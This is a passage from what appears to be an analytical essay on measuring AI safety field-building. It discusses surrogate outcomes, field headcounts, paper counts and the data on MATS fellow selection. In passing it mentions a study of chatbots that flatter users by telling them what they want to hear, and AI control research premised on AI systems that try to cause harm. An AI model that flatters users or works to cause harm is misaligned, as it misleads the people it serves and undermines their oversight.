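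- Surrogacy: *A* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X* in the new experiment. Having a job after one year must capture everything that the fellowship does for later careers. Suppose fellows also make friends who keep them in the field, so that 70% of fellows with a job stay rather than 60%. The true effect is then 17 points, but the index still gives 10.
- Comparability: *Y* given *S* and *X* has the same distribution in the old sample and the new experiment. If jobs have become less secure, and only 40% of people with a job after one year now stay, the true effect is 6 points.

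A common cause, such as determination, would also make the estimate in the example wrong. The fellowship gets 20 in every 100 fellows into jobs they wouldn't otherwise have had, and these people may be less determined than those who would have found jobs unaided. If only 30% of them stay, the true effect is 4 points.

The funder can't check any of this with the data she has because, as Athey and colleagues point out, their assumptions together have no testable implications while the long-term outcome is missing. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) shows how to correct for some hidden common causes with extra measurements. But its method still assumes that no effect bypasses the surrogates, because nobody can estimate such an effect without seeing treatment and outcome for the same people. The best available check is to try the method on old experiments whose long-term results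 are already known.

### Tests against known outcomes

Athey and colleagues tested such an index on GAIN, a job-training and job-search programme that California evaluated by random assignment in the late 1980s. They used employment in Riverside during the first six quarters of the experiment to predict the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, and the prediction was very close to the actual effect. Tracking that effect directly would have taken more than six years to give a comparable estimate, and using any single quarter alone gave a badly biased one. The Riverside index also predicted the programme's effects well in three other counties. But early employment is much more closely related to later employment than jobs in AI safety are to the risk of catastrophe.

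The method did less well in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023), which tested it on nine randomised trials in developing countries. The treatments included cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy, and the trials had long-term results from 5 to 20 years later. For each trial, Bernard, Lee and Wang calculated the actual long-term effect, then hid the treated group's long-term results, built an index from the control group and estimated the effect again.

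All ten versions of the method gave estimates that were too low on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. The average true effect was only 0.105, so the method underestimated it by about half. Bernard and colleagues attribute this to missing surrogates and flaws in the predictive model. They suggest treating such estimates as a reasonable lower bound, but the errors varied a lot, and some estimates were too high. The standard errors were also about half the size of those from the real long-term results, so a user could easily be confident in a wrong estimate.

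This was a fairly easy test of comparability, because the index and the experiment came from the same trial. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Bernard (2020) tested the method on cash transfers for schoolchildren in Colombia. The method worked well over four or five years but poorly over ten, when important surrogates were missing. The later work on nine trials was inconclusive about whether longer gaps make the bias worse.

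Technology companies have much more data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, analysed 200 randomised tests at Netflix, covering 1,098 variants of its personalisation algorithms. They compared an index based on 14 days of data with the measured effect over 63 days. If Netflix launched every change with a positive and statistically significant effect, the two methods would lead to the same decision about 95% of the time.

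That figure flatters the index, because most changes weren't worth launching on either method. Precision and recall are more useful here. Precision is the share of the index's launches that the 63-day data supported, which was 79%. Recall is the share of the changes worth launching on the 63-day data that the index also picked out, which was 65%. Together with the 95%, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 changes:

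| | Worth launching after 63 days | Not worth launching after 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Index says launch | 62 | 17 |
| Index says don't launch | 34 | 887 |

A company that never launched anything would have agreed with the 63-day results about 90% of the time.

The index never favoured a change that turned out to be significantly harmful after 63 days. Zhang and colleagues think Netflix can accept missing a third of the good changes, since shorter tests would let it run up to four times as many, and it would need only about 53% more to make up the loss. A funder who backs a few dozen programmes a year can't compensate for her misses by running many more tests. The Netflix outcome was also an average over all 63 days, so over a fifth of the data in it came from the same 14 days as the index.

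*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. They also thought that it is often hard to find a better surrogate than the short-run version of the outcome itself, such as a week of activity when the goal is six months of activity.

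The exceptions mostly involved content quality, pricing and attempts to get more money from users. Facebook, for example, gave content quality less weight for a random group of users. After a month they were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works only for experiments of the same kind as those it came from, and that validating one requires at least some long-run experiments. These conditions are hard for field-building to meet. A funder would need at least three randomised programmes with five years of follow-up to learn from experiments alone how three early measures, such as jobs, papers and citations, affect research output at the end of that period.

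### A convincing surrogate that failed

Some patients who survive a heart attack develop abnormal heart rhythms, or arrhythmias, which are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. Drugs can suppress these arrhythmias, so it seemed reasonable to expect that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

The trial's doctors confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's arrhythmia before randomly assigning the patient to the drug or a placebo. Everyone who entered the main part of the trial had therefore responded to treatment, as measured by the surrogate. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Two thirds of the deaths came from arrhythmia, which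 the drugs were supposed to prevent.

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early, because too many patients died of cardiac causes in their first two weeks on it and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Doctors had a plausible mechanism, a strong correlation and proof that the drugs changed the surrogate, which is more than anyone has for the effect of field size on catastrophe. They discovered their mistake because deaths were common enough to count within a year.

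CAST doesn't show that surrogates are usually misleading, and people can stretch its result too far. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, objects that doctors have applied the result to many heart conditions the trial never studied. This is also a failure of comparability, but here the mistake may have kept people from a useful drug.

### A larger field that gets less done

The same paradox could occur in field-building. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each do one unit of useful work a year. A new programme brings in 20 newcomers who each do half a unit, and the existing researchers spend 15% of their time mentoring them.

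| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 120 |
| Work by existing researchers | 100 | 85 |
| Work by newcomers | 0 | 10 |
| Total work | 100 | 95 |

Headcount rises by 20% while output falls by 5%, because the programme also affects output by a route other than headcount. Headcount looked like a sensible proxy because more researchers usually do more work. For the field to break even, the newcomers would have to do 0.75 units of work each, or mentoring would have to take only 10% of the researchers' time.

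The result also depends on when the funder measures output. If the newcomers do a full unit each from the second year and need no more mentoring, output rises to 120, and the field makes up the lost 5 units within three months. The programme was a mistake for someone who expects the decisive events within the first year, but a good investment for almost anyone else, as long as the newcomers stay.

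Measuring quality as well as size helps only if the funder tracks total output, adjusted for quality, which would show the problem in the first year. Average output per person would be a poor warning because it would fall from 1 to about 0.92 even if mentoring took no time, in which case the field as a whole would get more done.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger of a surrogate paradox. They carry over easily to field size:

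- Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that avoids the surrogate? Mentoring does this in the example, and a programme that also interests people in building more powerful AI systems would be another case.
- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because of a common cause? Faster progress in AI probably increases both the danger and the number of people who want to work on it. Risk could then be highest when the field is largest, even if every researcher reduces it.
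- Might the treatment change the surrogate for different people from those whose surrogate affects the outcome? Bibaut and colleagues describe a change that gets loyal subscribers to watch much more and puts off those who were about to cancel, so that viewing rises and subscriptions fall. A course could similarly add hundreds of beginners and distract the few researchers whose work AI companies actually use.

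A surrogate is fairly safe if the answer to all three questions is "probably not". It's hard to give that answer to any of them when the surrogate is the AI safety field's size.

### Why nobody can estimate the link to catastrophe

The surrogate index needs a past sample that records both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome. No such sample exists for AI catastrophe, because the field has grown a great deal but no catastrophe of the kind its funders fear has happened. Since the outcome has never varied, a regression on that record would predict the same outcome whether the field had ten researchers or ten thousand. It would therefore estimate that every programme has no effect, and that estimate would be worthless.

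A funder could use two kinds of substitute sample to inform her judgement, though neither would let her check it. One is other fields that deal with rare disasters, such as nuclear safety, but she would have to assume that researchers affect the risk in the same way there as in AI. The other is smaller AI accidents, which do vary, but a programme might prevent these without making a catastrophe any less likely.

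In practice she has to supply E[*Y* | *S*, *X*] from her own opinion of how much a field of a given size and quality reduces the risk. The forum contributor's figure for a year of work is about 800 million times Tarsney's lower bound, so she could know exactly how many researchers a fellowship added and still have little idea what the fellowship was worth.

Quality weights are a matter of opinion too. Athey and colleagues use a regression on past outcomes to set the weight of each measure they combine, but an evaluator who counts a year of a leading researcher's time as ten years of a student's has chosen that ratio by judgment, without data on catastrophes. The weights may still be sensible, and including quality makes the proxy less likely to miss something important.

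Bernard and colleagues' estimates erred on the low side because their method mostly missed benefits. Field-building proxies won't necessarily do the same. In AI safety, a headcount could miss a programme's harmful effects and so make the programme look better than it is.

### Which steps can be tested

The chain from programme to lower risk has five links, and evaluators can test some of the steps between them:

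| Step | What an evaluator could look at | How far she can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Programme → careers | Jobs of participants and of similar applicants who missed out | Well, within a few years |
| Careers → research or policy output | Work by newcomers, and any work that their mentors gave up | Partly, because she has to judge its quality |
| Output → adoption | Documents and interviews on why a company or government acted | Partly, because cases are few and have many causes |
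| Adoption → lower risk | Whether a safety test catches flaws that researchers planted, for example | Only for narrow failures, not for catastrophe |

A funder could use the surrogate index for the early steps. A fellowship with enough alumni could estimate how jobs and papers after one year predict research output after five, then apply that relationship to its newest fellows. If it also chose some fellows by lottery, it would have a reasonable early estimate of its effect on output. It could check that estimate against actual output four years later, much as Athey and colleagues did with job training.

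Success at the early steps doesn't guarantee success at the later ones. Careers can stand in for lower risk only if all the programme's effects on risk pass through the careers that the evaluator counts. A fellow who leaves AI safety to build commercial AI systems may affect the risk without being counted. An evaluator can reduce this problem by recording where every fellow goes, including those who leave the field.

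### When the proxy becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. In the terms of the surrogate index, this is a failure of comparability. The old sample shows what usually came with a high score when nobody was trying to raise it, and that can change once people try.

Sigerson and colleagues give an example they call metric gaming. A company notices that users who are active seven days after a test begins also tend to be active after sixty. It starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, and the seven-day figure goes up. But people who open an app because of a notification differ from people who come back on their own, so seven-day activity no longer predicts sixty-day activity as it did before.

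Suppose that 60 of every 100 people a fellowship places in AI safety jobs go on to do five years of useful work. A funder then starts paying the fellowship for each placement. The staff find short contracts for another 40 people, which raises placements from 100 to 140, but only two of the 40 stay. At the old rate, the funder expects 84 people to do five years of useful work, but only 62 will, even though the staff reported every placement honestly. The staff could raise their numbers with even less effort by admitting people who already had job offers, or by counting ordinary software jobs at AI companies as safety work.

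Funders can also distort a field through what they support. Bibaut and colleagues cite research on cancer drugs as evidence that scientists may favour treatments they can evaluate quickly. In AI safety, a fellowship can report its placements within a year, while someone who spends ten years building trust between governments may have no measurable results for most of that time. A funder who rewards growth in headcount will tend to choose the fellowship, regardless of which work reduces risk more.

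Keeping the proxy secret would prevent some gaming, but grantees need to know roughly what a funder wants. She can still avoid paying per placement, and she can check what a random sample of the people placed are doing two years later. If the share doing useful work falls as placements rise, she should stop using the old rate.

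## Headcounts: measuring the size of the field

To use the size of the field as a proxy, a funder needs to know how big it is and how fast it is growing. The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025. McAleese counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. He estimates that there are about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety research and about 500 in non-technical work, such as governance, policy and advocacy. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), his figures were about 300 for technical work and 100 for non-technical work.

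If both counts are right, the field nearly tripled in three years. But some of the increase comes from changes in what McAleese counted.

### How McAleese counted

To find organisations, McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports. He visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety, guessing the fraction for organisations that also do other work. His technical table lists 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active in 2025, with 604 FTEs. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40) and METR (31). His non-technical table lists 45 organisations with 489 FTEs, a tenth of them at the European AI Office.

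McAleese gives no margins of error for 2025. For 2022, he estimated 277 people in the technical field (range 99 to 558) and 86 in the non-technical field (range 41 to 203). He added up the low and high estimates for every organisation, which makes the ranges too wide unless all his errors go in the same direction. The ranges also leave out any organisation he failed to find. Taken at face value, they mean that the technical field could have grown by as little as 8% or as much as sixfold between 2022 and 2025.

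### Why the growth rates disagree

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% in organisations. For non-technical work he gives roughly 30% for both. His two estimates imply faster growth:

- Technical: (600 ÷ 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 26% a year
- Non-technical: (500 ÷ 100)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 71% a year

The curves cover 15 years and the estimates only the last three, which could explain part of the gap. McAleese's method for estimating past headcounts explains more of it. He applies each organisation's 2025 staff figure to every year since its founding, so DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in 2010, when the company had only just started. This inflates the early years and flattens the curve. For the same reason, his 2025 table gives 386 technical FTEs for 2022, over 100 more than he counted at the time, and growth of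 only 16% a year since then. In his 2022 post, he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from zero and got 28% a year.

The 30% growth figure for non-technical work is also odd because McAleese says a straight line fits the data well. Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

The lists changed too. The 2022 technical list had 21 named groups and a row of 80 "other" people, such as independent researchers, students and MATS participants. The 2025 list has no such row, but it includes many organisations missing from the earlier one, some of which already existed in 2022. Sorting the 2025 staff by employer gives:

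| Employer | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| On the 2022 list | 223 | 166 |
| Not on the 2022 list, founded by 2022 | 143 | 128 |
| Not on the 2022 list, founded since 2023 | 238 | 195 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

The 21 named technical groups grew from 197 FTEs in 2022 to 223 in 2025, or about 4% a year. The 271 FTEs in the second row may include new hires, but also people whom McAleese overlooked in 2022 or put under "other". The 433 in the third row are better evidence of real growth, because their organisations didn't exist yet in 2022 and so couldn't have been overlooked. However, some of these staff presumably came from other safety jobs.

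McAleese's older model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he counted 604, a quarter more. The model's figure for 2022 was also too low, at about 200 compared with his count of 277, so the 2025 gap doesn't by itself show that the field grew faster than expected.

### Who counts as working on AI safety

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Many academics work on AI safety more or less full-time without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. Some staff of safety organisations do other work, which inflates the count, but the researcher expected the people missed to outnumber them. McAleese agreed that he was using these organisations' staff as a proxy for the field, and said he might add an "other" category. In a 2024 thread, *What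 happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he had already said he suspected that academic numbers were growing faster than those at new effective altruist organisations.

The CHAI researcher also corrected CHAI's entry from 10 technical FTEs to about 18. McAleese had put CHAI at 25 in 2022, so his tables show it shrinking by 60%, while the corrected figure implies a drop of about 28%. Another complaint was that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical table includes only one, at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 FTEs.

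Some of McAleese's non-technical entries are probably too high. He lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, up from 4 in 2022. A staff member there guessed that only about a quarter of them worked on the relevant kind of governance, and expected other broad institutes to have the same problem. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated and offered to lower the figure. The staff member also asked why he had included DeepMind but not other frontier companies, and he promised to add more. The non-technical table lists 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind, but none for Anthropic.

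Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026, but a partial one suggests that McAleese's company figures are low. Parmy Olson made a rough estimate in her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese has 25. Replacing his total of 105 for the four companies with Olson's figure would raise the whole field from 1,093 to about 1,360. However, Mentat complains that Olson's count lacks a definition of safety work, and it includes six more months of hiring than McAleese's.

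*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, from 80,000 Hours, suggests that even 1,100 may be an undercount, because that figure covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power.

BlueDot has reached nearly 1,000 people with full-time AI safety jobs, a number equal to about nine tenths of McAleese's total. Either BlueDot has taught almost the whole field, or its definition of an AI safety job is much broader than his. A funder who divides one figure by the other will not get a meaningful estimate of BlueDot's share of the field.

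### Counting papers and profiles

One alternative is to count people by how they describe themselves. McAleese found about 45 Google Scholar profiles with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. Scholars choose their own tags, so someone who adds this one because it is fashionable will look like a newcomer to the field. In 2022 McAleese checked the profiles and found only about 8 people who didn't work at an organisation on his list. Repeating this check on the 2025 profiles would show how much governance research now happens outside the listed organisations.

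Publications are a better record of the past than staff pages. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine-learning model to find articles on AI safety in a large research database. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year, but AI safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

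ETO defines AI safety research very broadly. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, included clusters on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which many people who worry about catastrophe would leave out. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that people in the field disagree about whether the term should cover such topics.

The articles give some idea of what McAleese's list misses in China. On ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, 12% of articles have at least one author from a Chinese organisation, even though ETO leaves out work published only in Chinese. McAleese's one Chinese group makes up under 2% of his technical FTEs. Chinese output also grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for American output, so a list that underrepresents China may underestimate the field's growth as well as its size. Comparing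 ETO editions is risky, though, because the latest one changed how ETO identifies authors' employers and classifies research fields, as described in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a project that BlueDot helped to fund, gives a narrower count. It used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Fairness, truthfulness and general reliability were categorised separately from AI safety. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, 48 in 2022, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which hasn't taken place yet this year.

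These measures give very different growth rates:

| Measure | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical FTEs | 2022–2025 | 26% |
| McAleese's non-technical FTEs | 2022–2025 | 71% |
| Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" | 2022–2025 | about 88% |
| ETO's safety articles | 2018–2023 | 33% |
| Safety papers at the three conferences | 2022–2025 | 149% |
| Safety papers as a share of all papers there | 2022–2025 | 85% |

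The number of safety papers at conferences grew fifteenfold in the three years in which McAleese's count of technical researchers doubled. Over that time, the conferences accepted about two and a half times as many papers overall, and most of the safety papers came from people outside the organisations that specialise in safety. Some researchers may also have started sending to conferences what they would once have posted on a forum. These factors probably explain the difference better than a sevenfold rise in researchers' productivity.

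Paper counts also undercount some areas of work. Only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers were about policy and governance, where people mostly publish elsewhere. Only 9 were about AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The count also excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts.

### Why growth doesn't show that field-building worked

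A headcount, like a count of a fellowship's alumni in jobs, doesn't account for what would have happened anyway. If the field grew from 400 FTEs to 1,100 but would have reached 900 without field-building, then field-building added only 200.

McAleese's two counts make a particularly poor before-and-after test of field-building, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the first one. Public interest in AI then rose everywhere, including in places field-builders had not reached. McAleese's non-technical figures began to rise faster around 2023, and the share of conference papers about safety rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. Both changes are what one would expect if ChatGPT caused most of the growth, but they are also compatible with a large effect of field-building.

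Governments also hired people. The UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation account for 135 of McAleese's FTEs. None existed in 2022, and they make up nearly a fifth of the increase between his two sets of tables. AI companies have commercial reasons to employ safety researchers, since customers don't want a product that misbehaves. By Olson's figures, the four companies would employ more than a quarter of the field.

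The conference data also give some indication of where the growth came from. The compilers searched the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgments for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found at least one in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. By this measure, about 85% of the growth came from outside the network that safety funders support. The compilers estimate that they missed around a tenth of the affiliations, which is too few to change the result much.

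That 85% isn't an estimate of how much growth would have happened anyway. A doctoral student who took up AI safety after a reading group would count as an outsider unless the paper mentioned the group, and so would a professor who got interested through a paper that a safety funder had paid for. Conversely, some of the 150 would probably have appeared without help from safety funders.

There may be no single right way to divide the credit. Suppose a government opens an institute with 100 jobs that only people who have done a fellowship can fill. Without the institute, these people would have found no safety work, and without the fellowships, the jobs would have stayed empty. The institute and the fellowships each have a counterfactual effect of 100 people, so the government and the fellowships' funder can each truthfully claim all of the growth, even though the field has grown by only 100.

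Comparing yearly grants with yearly headcounts wouldn't show whether the grants caused the growth. Public alarm about AI brings in both donors and researchers, and a funder gives more when there are more people to fund, so the two figures would rise together even if the grants achieved nothing. Comparing AI safety with other subjects helps somewhat. If safety papers had kept their 2022 share of the three conferences, there would have been about 118 in 2025, so the conferences' own expansion doesn't explain the other 626. But ETO also reports that articles on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, and that growth can be explained without philanthropy, because the subject became useful and famous.

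A funder therefore needs evidence about particular programmes, starting with participants' accounts of what influenced them. She can still use the total headcount to judge how crowded the field is, which affects how much one more researcher is likely to add.

### What a usable measure would need

A headcount first needs a definition that stays the same from year to year. The definition should establish whether a fairness researcher counts, and how to count an institute where a quarter of the staff work on catastrophic risk. People will keep disagreeing about this, so it would make sense to publish both a narrow total and a broad one. When the definition does change, someone should apply the new one to earlier years as well. The conference project makes this possible by publishing its instructions to the language model along with all its data. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that runs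 ETO, has done something similar for jobs in AI development, applying one definition to American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. Job postings measure demand for workers rather than employment, but the same approach could track demand for safety researchers.

Researchers also need to repeat the census on the same date each year and record each organisation's staff at the time. Otherwise they will have to guess past staff numbers, for example by assuming that DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010. When they find an organisation they had missed, they should add it to the counts for the earlier years in which it existed, so that they don't mistake better searching for growth in the field.

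No list will be complete, but comparing two independent lists can show roughly how many people are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. Suppose a directory of safety organisations has 600 names, a list of conference authors has 500, and 100 people are on both. The directory covers a fifth of the authors. If it covers a fifth of everyone else too, the field has about 600 × 500 ÷ 100 = 3,000 people. People on one list are often more likely to be on the other, which would make the estimate too low.

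The census should also record seniority, because 600 FTEs could be 300 experienced researchers with 300 assistants, or 50 experienced researchers and 550 people looking for a mentor. A funder deciding between another introductory course and a programme for research managers needs to know which. Seniority is much easier to record than quality, though the two aren't the same.

Finally, a census needs to track people as they join, leave and move within the field. A field that gains 100 people and loses 90 grows by as much as one that gains 10 and loses none, but the first has a retention problem that more recruitment won't fix. If a university researcher who already works on AI safety joins a new government institute, McAleese's count rises by one, though the amount of safety research may not change. When Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, his active total lost its 10 technical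 FTEs, whether those people had left the field or joined another employer on his list.

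## Expert ratings, citations and selection records: measuring the field's quality

A headcount weights a leading researcher and a confused newcomer equally, so a funder also needs some measure of quality. Quality could mean the ability of the people, the value of their output or the field's choice of problems. One kind doesn't guarantee another, since able people can write excellent papers on a question that has no bearing on catastrophe. Evaluators judge people by test scores and mentors' ratings, and output mainly by citations. To judge the choice of problems, they have little more than the share of researchers on each topic and experts' opinions of what that share should be.

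### Papers and citations

In its call for applications to the summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that its fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations and an organisational h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each. By autumn, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* listed more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59.

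Citations therefore grew by a factor of about 2.6 in under a year, while the number of papers rose by about half. Better research may explain little of this. Papers keep collecting citations long after publication, and far more people are now writing papers that might cite them. The number of safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences has grown about fifteenfold since 2022, so if each still cites as many earlier safety papers as before, the number of citations from them has grown by the same factor.

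It's also unclear which organisation should get credit for a paper's citations. One paper that MATS features, a 2023 study of chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, and MATS appears to count one of them as its own. If MATS's total includes all of that paper's citations, the other 18 authors' employers and programmes can count the same citations in their totals.

A few famous papers can account for most of a citation total. An h-index has the opposite fault, because a single paper raises it by at most one, however much the paper changes what AI companies do. After the summer 2023 programme, a MATS staff member thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows were responsible for most of the impact. If so, an h-index gives almost no weight to the work that mattered most.

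Several things that a safety funder cares about don't show up in citations at all:

- Relevance to catastrophe. Someone who cites the chatbot study may want to stop powerful systems from deceiving people, or may just want a less annoying chatbot.
- Unpublished work. A test that a company uses only internally gets no citations, and neither does a result that its author holds back because it would help people build dangerous systems.
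- Policy work. A briefing that persuades a minister may never appear in an academic database.
- Work outside the current fashion. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to pick out concepts inside a language model, are popular, so a paper on them has many potential citers. A theoretical paper has few, whatever its merits.

Comparing papers of the same age on the same topic would remove the effects of time and some of the effects of fashion, but it would not help a funder decide whether the topic was worth studying.

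Pressure to produce something citable can also change what newcomers do. One MATS mentor recalled spending a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety and producing only a few blog posts. He believes this helped him think more deeply later. Fellows' careers benefit more from visible projects, so for a recent cohort he chose people who seemed happy to think for three months without producing one.

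### An unsigned analysis of MATS

The most detailed evidence on people comes from *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026), a set of 31 short studies of applications, ratings and publications for MATS cohorts 6 to 10. It lists no author. Its technical notes mention software bugs and a fact saved to "project memory", which suggests someone produced much of it with an AI coding assistant.

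Some details in the analysis match what MATS has published elsewhere. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the same current full name, Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, and its *Summer 2026* gives the same 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Other details conflict with MATS's publications or with each other. The analysis is dated 10 May 2026 and describes the summer programme as having just started, although MATS had scheduled it for June. It has ratings for 106 fellows in cohort 8, whereas MATS's *Summer 2025* puts that cohort at 98. Two chapters of the analysis also give different sample sizes for the same regression.

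It is probably a genuine internal document that nobody proofread. But it's not clear who wrote it or whether MATS approved it, so its figures alone are not enough reason to redesign a programme.

### How well applications predict ratings

Mentors at MATS rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The chapter *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tries to predict each fellow's average rating from application data such as education, coding test results and reviewers' scores. R² is the share of the variance in these averages that the prediction explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

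| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² adjusted for the number of predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The analysis's summary figure of "at most ~25%" is wrong for cohort 8 and slightly low for cohort 9. The raw R² values also overstate the fit, because a regression with many predictors and few people fits some of the noise. The last column shows the values after the usual correction, 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), where *n* is the number of fellows and *k* the number of predictors. The correction assumes five predictors in cohort 7 and nine afterwards, based on a reading of the chapter's list of features. On that assumption, the result for cohort 7 is no better than chance would produce.

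Even with an R² of 0.26, predicting ratings from applications would reduce the typical error by only about 14% compared with predicting the average rating for everyone.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that a randomly chosen applicant whom MATS accepted had a 70 to 78% chance of scoring higher on the coding test than a randomly chosen applicant it turned down. But among fellows, the rank correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.) The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

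### Why a good test can look useless

That recommendation doesn't follow, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits. Suppose that a test correlates with performance at *r* among all applicants, and that a programme admits people by their scores on it. The scores of those admitted are then more alike. If their spread is a fraction *u* of the spread in the whole pool, the correlation among them is roughly

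*u* × *r* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

Range restriction weakens the correlation between selection scores and later outcomes when only selected applicants are studied. If the correlation among all applicants (*r*) is 0.5, and the standard deviation of scores among those selected is 0.4 times that of all applicants (*u*), the correlation among those selected falls to 0.23. In a group of about 60 fellows, a correlation that small could easily come out near zero by chance.

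Selecting on several qualities makes this problem worse. Suppose a programme admits people whose marks for coding and research judgement add up to at least 10, and most of those admitted only just reach 10. A fellow with 8 for coding then tends to have 2 for judgement, and one with 3 for coding tends to have 7. If performance depends on the total, coding scores will barely predict it among fellows, though they would have predicted it well among applicants. So if a test predicts admission to MATS but not performance, the test may be useless, or MATS may be using a good test sensibly.

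*Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* has the same problem, which it reports. Anthropic and OpenAI gave 87 MATS applicants a five-hour research-engineering task that they had designed independently. MATS's overall application score had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the results (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26). All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection.

Programs can get around range restriction by admitting some applicants whom their scores would have excluded. Yale EA, a student group that runs an effective altruism fellowship, found no evidence after two years that its interview scores predicted which fellows would stay engaged. It then admitted everyone it interviewed so it could later check the scores against the whole group. MATS has better reasons to be selective, since its mentors' time is scarce. MATS says its current application process still includes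 a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for applicants to its experimental track.

The analysis concludes with more confidence that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, because research groups at MATS almost never choose applicants with the lowest scores. This shows that two stages of selection agree, but not whether the low scorers would have succeeded if chosen.

### What mentors' ratings measure

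The four ratings overlap, so they provide less information than four independent measures would. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single underlying factor explains 60 to 69% of their variance in cohorts 6 to 9. If the ratings were uncorrelated, the figure would be about 25%. The reported values imply an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

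The analysis attributes this to the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone affects their rating of each specific quality. A mentor who finds a fellow impressive in meetings might give her high marks for knowledge of AI safety without having tested it. But the correlations would look the same if good researchers tended to be good at all four things. To distinguish between these explanations, MATS could have different people rate different qualities and see whether the correlations shrink.

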